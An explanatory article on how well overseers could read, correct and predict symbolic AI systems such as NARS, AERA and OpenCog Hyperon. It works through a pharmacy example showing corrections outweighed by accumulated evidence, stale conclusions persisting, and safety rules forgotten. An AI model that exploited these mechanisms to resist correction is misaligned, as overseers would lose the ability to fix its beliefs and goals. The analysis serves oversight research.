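# Alignment prospects for AI systems that reason with insufficient knowledge and resources

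## What these systems are and what an overseer would want from them

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend it to pursue. Most alignment research in 2026 concerns neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting very many numbers, because the most capable AI systems are of that kind. Another line of AI research builds programs that keep a memory of separate statements and act by drawing conclusions from them. Some of these statements describe how things are (beliefs), and others describe what the program is to bring about (goals). Both are technical terms, and calling a stored statement a belief implies nothing about a mind. Such a memory is an explicit store, which means that someone can read, add, change or delete individual beliefs and goals.

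### The assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources

Several of these designs rest on a premise from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no perfect procedure for the problem it faces, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or memory to run one.

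The premise, which Wang calls the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR), requires a system to be finite, to work in real time, and to be open. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it must manage how it uses them. A system working in real time can receive new tasks at any moment, and its answers lose value the longer they take. People can tell or ask an open system anything in a form it can take in, even if the content contradicts what it already believes.

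Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes someone trying to save a file to a full disk. An ordinary computer lets the person decide what to delete. A computer that met the first demand would choose which files to delete itself. To extend the example to the other two demands, suppose that files keep arriving while the machine is choosing, so that it has no time to compare every old file with every new one, and that one of the new files contradicts a file it has kept. The machine will sometimes delete the wrong file. On Wang's account, no design can rule that out, because a system in this position has no guarantee that any solution is correct or the best available. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepts "good enough" solutions, but grants that people should prefer an optimal solution wherever they can get one.

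Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR) says more than that a system is finite, since every computer is. A finite system may still have enough resources if it only takes on tasks within its range, as most AI systems do. AIKR rules out that restriction. Programmers have dealt with parts of the problem separately, using mechanisms for forgetting, logics that tolerate incomplete knowledge, and algorithms that improve an answer until somebody interrupts them. Wang regards the parts as a single problem, and *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) argues that minor revisions of older models cannot solve it.

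Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, consider it superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in the definition. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that the first kind does not necessarily converge on the second as it gets more resources. This disagreement matters little to an overseer, because a machine that does work with insufficient knowledge and resources will have beliefs and goals that keep changing after its makers release it.

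### The systems

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is Wang's attempt to build on AIKR. An axiom is a statement that a logic treats as permanently true, and NARS has none about the world. As Xu explains in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), inputs arrive over time and computing power is limited, so every statement about the world has to stay open to revision. Each statement is written in a formal language called Narsese and has a truth-value, a pair of numbers that summarises the evidence. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, describes a Narsese sentence as a term with a punctuation mark and, optionally, a truth-value. For example, an arrow between "robin" and "bird" means that a robin is a kind of bird. In Xu's notation, a full stop marks a belief and an exclamation mark marks a goal, so NARS can store the same event as both.

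In Wang's design, programmers supply the grammar, inference rules and memory-control routines, which hardly change. Beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and can always be revised. Two programs implement this design. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) used OpenNARS, which is written in Java, for real-time visual reasoning. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) used OpenNARS for Applications, which gives more priority to efficiency in applied settings.

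The other design with AIKR at its base is the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA). Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, adopt Wang's assumption by name. An AERA system begins with a small "seed" of code from its designers. While it runs, it adds and discards components of its own, and builds models of its surroundings and of itself. Two design decisions matter a good deal for control. The designers do not let the system rewrite how it manages its motivations, because it might then cross the limits they set. They also give the operator no direct control over behaviour, only the ability to give indirect instructions, which the system evaluates against what it already knows. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, answered Wang with a variant of the definition that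 keeps the insufficient knowledge and resources but qualifies the adaptation.

OpenCog Hyperon shares some ancestry with NARS, since Wang worked on Novamente, the system from which OpenCog grew. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of OpenCog rebuilt around a shared graph, the AtomSpace. A link in this graph can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links, so the graph can hold complicated statements and even programs. The programs are written in a language called MeTTa and can rewrite the graph that contains them. In a simple lookup example from the paper, the graph records that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, and a query for robots returns Sophia. Several methods work on the same graph, including Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic for uncertain reasoning, and a form of program evolution.

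Hyperon shares part of AIKR. It reasons about uncertain statements and rations attention by passing importance values from item to item. But its designers started from a different idea, achieving complex goals in complex environments. They expect the system to represent some goals explicitly and others to arise implicitly as it organises itself, so a person reading the list of explicit goals would miss the implicit ones.

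Hyperon is only partly non-neural. Ben Goertzel, who leads the project, and his colleagues plan to include neural networks, such as large language models, as "neural lobes" that the rest of the system can query. They want to use networks for much of perception and movement, and perhaps for language. SecurityBrief Asia quotes Goertzel listing deep neural nets, logic systems and evolutionary learning among the approaches the framework is meant to combine. A network attached to the AtomSpace may not share the properties of the statements in it.

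Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories and processes meant to support many mental abilities at once. Allen Newell, John Laird and others developed Soar, and the psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R as a model of human thought. Both represent facts as symbols and apply if-then rules to them. One rule might be to fill the kettle if the goal is tea and the kettle is empty. Neither starts from AIKR, but both overlap with it. Newell's criteria for such architectures, which Anderson later restated with a colleague, include learning and real-time operation but not openness to every kind of content.

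Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, surveyed 84 architectures and judged that symbolic ones excel at planning and reasoning but cope less well with perception and changing surroundings. Most of those begun after 2000 mix symbols with other methods, and Soar itself has had non-symbolic elements since its ninth version. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also warn against confusing an architecture with the agents people build in it. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, which Soar does not supply, so an overseer who had studied Soar thoroughly would still have to study Rosie.

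BDI agents are named for beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are possible goals, and intentions are the goals the program has committed to. A delivery robot might believe that the lift is broken, desire to deliver two parcels, and intend to carry the first one up the stairs. An early example is the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI International. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that Laird considers BDI a toolkit for building agents, not a cognitive architecture, because an architecture must also develop and must apply its knowledge to new tasks. BDI gives a program an explicit store but does not commit it to AIKR. The programmer decides how the program copes with missing knowledge and whether it learns at all.

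### Statements and weights

Suppose a machine runs the stockroom of a hospital pharmacy and has learned that insulin belongs in the refrigerator. If the machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, this fact is one statement or a handful, and a technician can search for every item that mentions insulin. A neural network could learn the same fact and answer the same questions about it, but its knowledge is spread over numerical weights that training adjusts together. A weight that affects the answer about insulin usually affects many other answers too, and the network has no entry for insulin that a technician could look up and delete.

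This difference is in the form knowledge takes. A legible statement can still be false, and researchers may find ways to locate and alter what a network has learned even without explicit entries. Some parts of an explicit store are also harder to inspect than others. The AtomSpace can contain "grounded" atoms, which stand for code or data outside MeTTa, from ordinary arithmetic to a whole neural network. Adam Vandervorst, a Hyperon developer, points out that nobody can query the definition of a grounded atom as they would a normal one, so its author has to supply a description. Anyone reading the store then depends on that description being right.

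### What an overseer has to do

Value specification means stating what a system should pursue and avoid so that it acts as intended. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system believes and wants, to foresee what it will do, and to correct it. For the pharmacy machine, the two come down to five tasks:

- Read a belief: find out where the machine's memory places insulin, and on what evidence.
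- Correct the belief if it is wrong, in such a way that the correction lasts.
- State a goal, such as keeping enough insulin in stock, so that the machine pursues this and not something that merely resembles it.
- Foresee what follows from the goal, for instance that the machine will cancel orders for other drugs to make room.
- Check the whole: establish that nothing in the store, alone or in combination, leads to conduct that the hospital would forbid.

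AIKR affects several of these. A technician may be able to edit the statement about insulin in a minute, but a system that stays open to new evidence can revise the corrected statement as readily as it revised the old one. In AERA the difficulty starts earlier, because the system evaluates an operator's instruction rather than automatically adopting it.

Understanding the rules by which a system reasons is not enough to foresee what it will do. Wang argues that machines built on known principles of intelligence would remain comprehensible even if they outdid people at particular problems, because people would still understand the principles they follow. Yet Wang also holds that NARS may treat the same task differently the second time, because its experience has changed and it draws on a different selection of beliefs. Its designers can record how it dealt with a task and study the record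 afterwards, but the same process may never occur again. Nivel and colleagues expect the same of AERA, and restrict it to missions that do not require strict determinism.

Size matters most when an overseer wants to check the whole knowledge store. Alexey Potapov, who helped design MeTTa, says one of Hyperon's two main challenges is scaling its graph to hold at least as much information as large language models have taken in. No one could read all of a store that size. NARS is also hard to check because, as Wang accepts, its beliefs may contradict one another at any given moment, even though the system works to reduce the conflicts.

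Keeping beliefs and goals as explicit statements might make all five of these tasks easier than they are with a neural network, or it might help with little beyond reading and correcting single items. How much it helps could also differ between a small BDI program whose rules never change and a NARS that has been learning for years.

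## How beliefs are weighed, revised and forgotten

Suppose the pharmacy machine has the belief that eye drops are shelf stock, so they go on an open shelf and not in the refrigerator. Eleven delivery notes have confirmed it. Then the manufacturer changes the formula, the new drops spoil at room temperature, and a pharmacist tells the machine that eye drops are not shelf stock. If the machine runs on NARS, it applies the same arithmetic to this denial as to the delivery notes, and the denial may carry too little weight to change where the machine puts the bottles.

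### Frequency and confidence

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Wang (2011) argues that any system open to new evidence needs at least two, because a single degree of belief lacks the information needed to revise it. A belief held to degree 0.9 might rest on ten cases or ten thousand, and the next case should change it far more if it rests on only ten.

Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines both numbers from amounts of evidence. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence for a statement and w is the total amount, positive and negative together, then:

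- frequency f = w+/w
- confidence c = w/(w + k)

The constant k is positive and usually 1. Each kind of eye drops that the machine has recorded as shelf stock is a piece of positive evidence for the statement that eye drops are shelf stock, and each kind recorded as not shelf stock is a piece of negative evidence. Shared properties also count, so if all shelf stock comes in sealed packaging and eye drops do too, that is another piece of positive evidence.

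With k = 1, one unit of evidence gives a confidence of 0.5, nine units give 0.90, and 99 units give 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, which would take an infinite amount of evidence. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, interprets confidence as the relative stability of a belief when further evidence arrives. If the next unit of evidence is negative, a belief with one positive unit falls to a frequency of 0.5, while a belief with 99 positive units falls only to 0.99. Low confidence therefore differs from low frequency. As Xu points out, a statement absent from memory is unknown (c = 0), whereas one the system takes to be false has f = 0 and confidence above zero.

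NARS gets truth-values from the input or from its inference rules, not by counting cases. Xu compares the definitions above to a physical standard, which fixes a unit even though nobody checks each measurement against it. Whoever chooses the default truth-value therefore has a good deal of influence. According to *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018), OpenNARS gives a judgment entered without a truth-value a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, written (1.0; 0.9). *DriftScript* has the same default. One typed sentence thus weighs as much as nine units of evidence. Eleven delivery notes entered this way add up to 99 units, which puts the belief that eye drops are shelf stock at (1.0; 0.99).

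### Drawing conclusions and choosing between them

Suppose the machine also has the belief that shelf stock is safe at room temperature, at (1.0; 0.90). The deduction rule takes two beliefs that share a term, here "shelf stock", and links the other two terms. If the premises have truth-values (f1; c1) and (f2; c2), the conclusion has

(f1f2; f1f2c1c2).

The machine concludes that eye drops are safe at room temperature, with a truth value of (1.0; 0.89), where the second number is confidence. Confidence drops with each further step. An example in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) starts from three facts, each with a value of (1.0; 0.9): Tweety is a robin, robins are birds, and birds are animals. After two deductions, the conclusion that Tweety is an animal has a confidence of 0.73.

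Generalising from cases gives weaker conclusions. If Tweety is a robin and Tweety is yellow, NARS concludes that robins are yellow, but only at (1.0; 0.45). With k = 1, no single generalisation step can produce a confidence above 0.5, so the system builds a firm generalisation by pooling many weak ones.

When the memory holds several answers to a question, a choice rule picks one. In Wang's specification, if the question is about a single statement, the rule picks the answer with the higher confidence. If the question has different possible answers, such as which supplier is reliable, it picks the one with the higher expectation, e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, which pulls the frequency towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. The notes in *Inference Rules*, on Temple University's website, include a puzzle about two candidates, one with 19 successes in 20 trials and one with n successes in n trials.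 With k = 1 they tie at n = 6, so a supplier with seven perfect deliveries ranks above one with 19 out of 20. With k = 2, the supplier with the perfect record needs ten deliveries to rank higher. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and doubts that anyone can say which value is best.

### Why a correction may not be enough

The pharmacist's denial is handled by the revision rule, which combines separate evidence about the same statement by adding the amounts. A denial at (0.0; 0.90) carries nine units of negative evidence. Added to the 99 positive units behind the existing belief, it brings the total to 108, so the new frequency is 99/108 and the new confidence is 108/109. The belief moves from (1.0; 0.99) to about (0.92; 0.99). The machine still has a strong belief that eye drops go on the shelf, even though the pharmacist found the right statement, read it without difficulty and directly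 contradicted it.

A stronger denial does more:

| Denial entered | Units of negative evidence | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0; 0.50) | 1 | (0.99; 0.990) |
| (0.0; 0.90) | 9 | (0.92; 0.991) |
| (0.0; 0.99) | 99 | (0.50; 0.995) |
| (0.0; 0.999) | 999 | (0.09; 0.999) |

To lower the frequency to 0.5, the pharmacist has to match the existing 99 units, which requires a confidence of 0.99. Changing k would not help, because k cancels out of the pooled frequency.

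A small fall in frequency may not change what the system does. After the denial at 0.90, the expectation of the belief drops from 0.995 to 0.91. DriftNARS, the engine for which DriftScript was written, executes an operation when its expectation exceeds a threshold that the user can set. In one published test program, it did so at 0.79.

In *OpenNARS for Applications*, Hammer and Lofthouse present this growing resistance as an advantage over reinforcement learning, the method of training a program by rewards. In reinforcement learning the designer has to set how fast the program changes its estimates, usually by trial and error, whereas in NARS the rate depends on the amount of evidence. A default entry moves a belief with nine units of evidence halfway towards the new value, and a belief with 99 units one twelfth of the way. Weighing beliefs by the amount of evidence is sensible for estimating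 how often a supplier is late. It is less suitable when one observer has better information than all the others, or when the older evidence is out of date, for example because it describes a product that no longer exists.

The formulas contain no term for who supplied the evidence. An overseer's authority must come from the confidence value on the input, and anyone else who can enter a value of 0.999 has the same authority. Wang's specification also treats each occurrence of a repeated sentence as separate evidence, so the pharmacist could reach 0.5 by entering the default-strength denial eleven times. A faulty scanner could undo the correction in the same way. An overseer cannot settle the matter permanently, because the language accepts only confidence values below 1.

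Wang notes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that neutralising a belief with its negation makes later revisions harder, because it raises the total amount of evidence. After the denial at 0.99, the eye-drops belief rests on 198 units of evidence. If the manufacturer went back to the old formula, it would take another 792 positive units, or 88 entries at default strength, to raise the frequency to 0.9.

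Wang, Li and Hammer describe a mental operation, an action that NARS can take on its own memory, that lowers the confidence of a belief so that new evidence can change it more. If the confidence of the eye-drops belief were lowered from 0.99 to 0.90 before the pharmacist spoke, the ordinary denial would bring its frequency to 0.5. But the system's own inferences trigger this operation, so an overseer who relied on it would need the system to doubt the right belief. A technician with direct access to memory could make the same change by hand.

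OpenNARS for Applications offers another route because it keeps a belief about the present moment separate from its long-term summary. It uses the present-moment belief if that belief falls within a set time window, and otherwise uses the summary. A pharmacist who entered the denial as a current event could change the machine's behavior at once, but after the window closed the machine would return to the summary, where the denial is one more entry among the delivery notes.

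### What happens to conclusions already drawn

Some older belief-revision programs record the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that withdrawing an assumption also withdraws whatever depended on it. *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space* cites Gärdenfors and Rott for the classical guidelines, including that a knowledge base should be consistent whenever possible and contain everything that follows from it. NARS guarantees neither, and its revision rule withdraws nothing, so the two beliefs that go into a revision both remain valid afterwards. The pharmacy machine, for example, had concluded that eye drops are safe at room temperature before the pharmacist stepped in. A technician who later opened its memory could find three versions of that belief, at (1.0; 0.99), (0.0; 0.90) and (0.92; 0.991). The choice rule would return the third, which pools the other two, because its confidence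 is the highest by about 0.001.

When a conclusion is corrected, NARS can also revise the premises behind it. In Wang's Tweety example, someone enters a denial that Tweety is an animal, at (0.0; 0.9). Pooling it with the derived conclusion gives (0.23; 0.92). NARS then combines the denial with its other beliefs to derive evidence against its original premises. The frequency of "birds are animals" falls to 0.93, "Tweety is a robin" to 0.93, and "robins are birds" to 0.96. These revisions can take many steps. In the run printed in *Inference Rules*, which has premises at (1.0; 0.60) and (1.0; 0.30) and a denied conclusion, the revised conclusion appears at step 2, the revised weaker premise at step 13, and the revised stronger premise at step 58. Until step 58, a question about the stronger premise would get the old answer.

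The rules distribute blame by weight of evidence, which may have little to do with where the mistake lies. In the same run, the weaker premise fell to a frequency of 0.47 and the stronger one only to 0.86. In the pharmacy example, a true general premise loses more than the false particular one that caused the error. Suppose the pharmacist denies the conclusion, that eye drops are safe at room temperature, at (0.0; 0.99). The conclusion falls to about (0.08; 0.99), as it should. But the false premise, that eye drops are shelf stock, has 99 units of evidence and falls only to 0.99. The true premise, that shelf stock is safe at room temperature, has nine units and falls to 0.90.

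The rules are weaker still in the other direction, from premise to conclusion. A denial that eye drops are shelf stock has f = 0, and when the deduction rule multiplies by zero, the result has no confidence. This is reasonable, since a product kept off the shelf might still be safe at room temperature, but it means the denial alone supplies no evidence against the stored conclusion. The machine can also derive the conclusion again from the pooled premise, which gives (0.92; 0.82). Because the new version rests partly on the same delivery notes as the old one, NARS may not pool them and has to choose between them. The choice rule favours higher confidence, so the old conclusion, at (1.0; 0.89), stands. Even a denial strong enough to bring the premise to 0.5 produces a new version at only (0.50; 0.45), which has lower confidence still. Under Wang's published rules, an outdated conclusion can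 therefore persist after its premise is corrected, for as long as it stays in memory, so the pharmacist would do well to deny both the premise and the conclusion.

NARS gives every input a serial number and attaches to each belief a list of the inputs behind it, which Wang calls a stamp, to track which beliefs rest on the same evidence. Given that robins are birds and birds are animals, an engine running DriftScript prints the conclusion that robins are animals with the stamp [2,1]. Stamps are useful to an overseer because, if input 7 is a delivery note that turns out to be forged, a search for 7 should find every belief that depends on it.

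But the record has a maximum length. When NARS combines two beliefs, it interleaves their stamps and drops whatever does not fit. Suppose the limit is four, and one belief rests on inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other on 5, 6, 7 and 8. The conclusion keeps 1, 5, 2 and 6, so a search for input 7 will miss this conclusion. The check for shared evidence will also fail if NARS later compares the conclusion with a belief about the same statement that rests on input 7. It will find no overlap, pool the two and count input 7 twice. Wang accepts this as undesirable but inevitable in a system with limited resources. Hahm's *NARS Python* sets the limit at 30 entries, which is ample for the eye drops after eleven deliveries but too few for a belief built up over a year of deliveries.

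### Probabilities in PLN, plain facts in Soar and BDI agents

OpenCog's Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) grew out of an attempt to use probability theory to do what NARS does. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, describes the original idea as reasoning somewhat like NARS when evidence is scarce and more like Bayesian statistics when it is plentiful. A PLN belief also has two numbers, a strength, which is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and a confidence, which is how certain that estimate is.

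The main difference is that PLN also assigns probabilities to terms. The probability of "shelf stock" is the chance that an item picked at random, in the relevant context, is shelf stock. If A, B and C are eye drops, shelf stock and things safe at room temperature, PLN's standard deduction formula is

sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC)/(1 − sB),

where sAB is the strength of "A is B" and sB and sC are the term probabilities. The first part covers the case in which eye drops are shelf stock, and the second the case in which they are not. Suppose that half of the pharmacy's products are shelf stock, that 90% of shelf stock is safe at room temperature, and that 60% of all products are. If eye drops are certainly shelf stock, the formula gives 0.9 for their safety. If they are certainly not, it gives 0.3, the rate among products off the shelf. NARS would draw no conclusion at all from the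 denied premise, while PLN replaces the old figure with a lower one.

How much this helps depends on the term probabilities. If the machine had estimated that 90% of all products are safe at room temperature, the formula would give 0.9 whether or not eye drops are shelf stock, and the pharmacist's correction would change nothing. An overseer of a PLN system therefore has to check the term probabilities too, which is difficult. Goertzel notes that they depend on context ("cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but a less probable one in cosmic physics) and that an intelligent system would usually have to infer them rather than observe them directly. Goertzel also calls the independence assumption behind the formula crude, though no cruder than those in comparable probabilistic methods.

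Goertzel reports that when term probabilities are highly uncertain, the two logics often give similar values for the product of the conclusion's two numbers. For deduction, this depends on the NARS formula, and Goertzel's paper uses a different one from Wang's specification and Xu. With premises at (0.8; 0.9), Goertzel's version of NARS and the simplified PLN both yield a product of 0.52, while the specification's formula yields 0.33. The specification's formula agrees with the other two when the premises have no negative evidence, but the agreement weakens as negative evidence accumulates.

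Both logics can keep working with contradictory beliefs. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so one pair of conflicting beliefs would make the whole store useless. NARS avoids this because each rule uses only two premises that share a term, so a conflict about eye drops does not affect unrelated beliefs about invoices. Goertzel points to work connecting PLN with paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

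Soar and BDI agents mostly don't use such numbers. Soar's working memory holds plain facts. If a rule added a fact as a consequence of others, Soar removes it when the rule's conditions no longer hold. A fact the agent added while carrying out an action stays until another action removes it. The belief base of a typical BDI agent is a list of facts that perception and the agent's plans add or delete. If the delivery robot believes that the lift is broken, a technician can delete the fact without having to outweigh earlier evidence. The correction lasts until something adds the fact again, and a single bad sensor reading can do that because the list doesn't record how much evidence there was before.

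Hammer and Lofthouse also point out that the user always supplies a BDI agent's plans, whereas NARS can learn its own and store them as beliefs. Its knowledge of how to act then resists correction as much as its knowledge of eye drops does. These beliefs also change with use. When OpenNARS for Applications observes the condition of a prediction, it immediately adds negative evidence, as though the prediction had failed, and adds a larger amount of positive evidence if the predicted event then occurs. An overseer who reads the belief between these two updates will see a lower value than it has after the second.

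### Priority and the chance of being consulted

A belief can have the right truth-value and still not affect what the system does. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) separates the logic, which determines what the system could derive, from the control mechanism, which determines what it does derive. The paper describes the logic as relatively stable and the control mechanism as still under development.

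NARS sorts its memory into concepts, one for each term, so everything about eye drops, for example, is stored together. Each concept, belief and task has a priority. A task is a new piece of information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. In each working cycle, OpenNARS picks a concept, then a task and a belief within it, and applies whatever rules fit the pair. It picks at random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be chosen. According to *Memory and Control*, another set of notes on Temple University's website, an item's priority depends mainly on how it arose, its quality, its past usefulness and its relevance to the present context.

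Suppose the concept "refrigerator" contains a belief that an alarm means the stock may have spoiled, and the machine has a 0.5% chance of selecting this belief each time it works on the concept. After 100 rounds, there is still a 61% chance that the machine has never used it. A technician who searched the memory during that time would find the belief there, correct and well supported.

Hammer and Lofthouse changed the method for OpenNARS for Applications. It processes the events with the highest priority and consults only beliefs in high-priority concepts that share a term with the event or are linked to it in time. This is more predictable than random selection, but a belief in a low-priority concept cannot be consulted until an event raises the concept's priority. The formula for new conclusions also gives exceptions less attention at the start, because they tend to be longer than the rules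 they limit. It multiplies several factors, one of which is 1/log2(1 + n), where n is the number of parts in the statement. A statement with three parts gets a factor of 0.5, while one with 15 parts, such as one that spells out when the usual rule does not apply, gets 0.25.

Overseers have limited influence over priority. A user of NARS can attach a priority to a task, but Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that the system modifies this value many times, so the system determines how much processing the task receives. The task's priority also drops once NARS has found a reasonably good solution, which slows the search for a better one.

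Satisfaction also affects priority. Wang, Li and Hammer have NARS compute how closely events match their desire-values, which measure how much each event contributes to the system's goals. Items associated with a high overall score gain priority, and items associated with a low one lose it. They call this a "pleasure-seeking" tendency and provide a parameter to adjust it. A belief about spoiled stock would usually come up when things were going badly, so this feedback would tend to lower its priority. The same design also gives more resources to concepts with extreme desire-values, favourable or unfavourable, which would raise it. Which effect is larger depends on the settings and the machine's history.

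### Decay and deletion

The priority of items in NARS's memory decays over time, and NARS deletes items to make room when the memory is full. Hammer and Lofthouse call the loss of priority relative forgetting and the deletion absolute forgetting. Wang acknowledges that NARS will forget low-priority beliefs that it may need later.

When its memory is full, OpenNARS for Applications discards the concept with the lowest usefulness first. To calculate usefulness, the system divides the number of times it has used a concept by one plus the time since it last did so. It then converts this raw score to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula raw/(raw + 1). Suppose the system has used the concept "refrigerator failure" twice, most recently 999 steps ago. Its usefulness is about 0.002. A concept for a new brand of paper cups, which the system has just formed and used once, scores 0.5. The system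 would therefore discard its beliefs about refrigerator failure before its beliefs about the paper cups.

This is a poor fit for safety knowledge, much of which concerns events that rarely happen. The formula measures how often and how recently the system used an item, not what would happen if the item were missing. An overseer could keep a rule in memory by re-entering it at intervals, but each entry also counts as new evidence, so the rule would become steadily harder to correct. The same competition for resources could leave too little for any process meant to repair the system's goals.

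Wang notes that forgotten beliefs may leave effects behind, and the stored conclusion about eye drops is an example. If the machine forgets the premises but keeps the conclusion, the conclusion's stamp still lists the serial numbers of the inputs it came from, but an overseer may no longer be able to read those inputs.

OpenCog separates the two kinds of forgetting more clearly. Each item in its AtomSpace has a short-term importance, which determines whether processes work on it now, and a long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. Importance spreads between related items, so an alarm can draw attention to what the system knows about refrigerators. Designers can also mark an item, such as the rule about refrigerator failure, as one the system must not delete, but it can still have too little short-term importance for any process to use it.

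ACT-R gives each stored fact an activation. Its basic part is the logarithm of a sum that has one term for each past use of the fact. Under the usual setting, each term is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since that use. Links to the current context and random noise are then added. A fact used ten times, all a minute ago, has a basic activation of about 0.3, and one used once an hour ago has about −4.1. If the total activation is below a threshold, ACT-R fails to retrieve the fact. Someone inspecting the memory store would still see the fact there, but the model behaves as though it had forgotten it.

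### Why the order of inputs matters

Revision only adds evidence together, so by itself it gives the same result in any order. Order matters because the machine also reasons between revisions. Suppose a denial that eye drops are shelf stock, at (0.0; 0.99), arrives before the machine has drawn any conclusion about safety. If the machine then reasons from the pooled belief, the conclusion that eye drops are safe at room temperature gets (0.50; 0.45). If the denial arrives an hour later, the machine already has that conclusion at (1.0; 0.89) and keeps it under the choice rule, so it would give the pharmacist a different answer from the same inputs.

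Timing also affects how the machine uses its resources. An instruction that arrives during a quiet period gets almost all of the machine's attention, while one that arrives during a rush competes with many other tasks and may be dropped before the machine has worked out its implications. Early experience also has a lasting advantage. In a stable environment, Wang expects NARS to form a stable structure of beliefs and to try its established methods first in new situations, changing them only if they fail.

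*DriftScript* gives a small example of how reasoning depends on resources. An agent outside a locked door has the goal of getting inside and knows that picking up a key will let it unlock the door. The engine can work backwards from the goal to the key. Whether it completes such a chain depends on how many cycles it has, the priority of the concepts involved and the decision threshold, and success is not guaranteed for chains of any length. An agent may therefore fail to act on a consequence that follows directly from two beliefs in its memory.

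Tests of one copy of a system provide only limited evidence about another. The value of k, the speed of forgetting and the default confidence of an input can all differ between implementations of NARS. Wang expects copies with different settings to behave somewhat differently even after the same experience. A hospital that tested the pharmacy machine and then increased the speed of forgetting to save memory would have to test it again, even though the change would not immediately alter any stored belief.

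## How a goal is written down and turned into action

To act, the pharmacy machine needs a goal as well as beliefs. Even if its beliefs about insulin were all correct, they wouldn't make it order any, because beliefs only describe what leads to what. NARS represents goals in the same language as beliefs and attaches the same kind of number pair to them.

### Wanting as a kind of believing

Suppose a pharmacist gives the machine the goal of having insulin in stock, with a desire-value of (1.0; 0.9). *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (Wang and Hammer, 2015) defines the desire-value of a statement S as the truth-value of "S implies D", where D stands for a state that satisfies all the system's goals. Consequences of S that are good or bad for those goals count as positive or negative evidence, so nine good consequences and one bad one give S a desire-value of (0.9; 0.91).

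Wang and Hammer call D "virtual" because nobody spells out its content and the system's memory does not contain it. D is used only to turn questions about what the system wants into questions about what it believes, which the existing inference rules can answer. A technician can therefore look up the desire-value of any single event, but no entry in memory describes the system's overall preference. The system builds that preference as it runs, from whichever goals it considers.

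When NARS derives a new goal, it first uses the revision rule to adjust the desire-value of the event in question. It pursues the event only if the event's expected desirability exceeds a threshold. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that a system that acted on each new goal at once might find afterwards that it had wrecked a more important one. Expected desirability is d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, the same formula the choice rule uses for beliefs. The pharmacist's goal has d = 0.95. An event with no evidence either way has d = 0.5, so the threshold has to be above 0.5 if the machine is to leave such events alone. Beliefs and desires come in degrees, but placing an order is a yes-or-no decision, and *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, a set of Temple University course notes, identifies the threshold test as the point where NARS has to make one.

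### From a goal to an order

NARS works out what to do by reasoning backwards from its goals. If A leads to C, and C is a goal, then A becomes a goal too. The definition of desire-value makes this an ordinary deduction, since "A implies C" and "C implies D" together give "A implies D", where D is the desired state.

Suppose the machine believes, at (0.9; 0.9), that if stock is low and it places an order, insulin will be in stock. The standard deduction formula then gives the following:

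1. The goal "insulin in stock" has a desire-value of (1.0; 0.9) and d = 0.95.
2. The sequence "stock is low, then order" gets (0.9; 0.73) and d = 0.79.
3. The machine observes, at (1.0; 0.9), that stock is low. The operation "order" gets (0.9; 0.59) and d = 0.74.

The machine places the order if its threshold is 0.7 but does nothing if the threshold is 0.75, even with the same goal and beliefs. Desirability falls further in longer chains. Even if every belief in a chain has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, desirability drops to 0.72 after seven steps and 0.69 after eight, though evidence from other lines of reasoning can raise it again. An overseer therefore has to know the threshold and the length of the chain, as well as the goal, to predict what the machine will do about insulin. Raising the threshold is also a crude way to make the machine careful, because it holds back protective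 actions along with harmful ones.

*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) describes how OpenNARS for Applications turns a goal into action. Given a goal, the program goes through its beliefs of the form "in situation X, operation O leads to this goal" and calculates how desirable each operation currently is. It executes the most desirable operation if its desirability passes the threshold. Otherwise, each situation X becomes a goal and competes for processing. Each new goal is ranked by its desirability multiplied by the priority of the goal it came from, and a goal from the user starts with a priority of 1. The program keeps a limited number of these beliefs for each outcome and drops the weakest.

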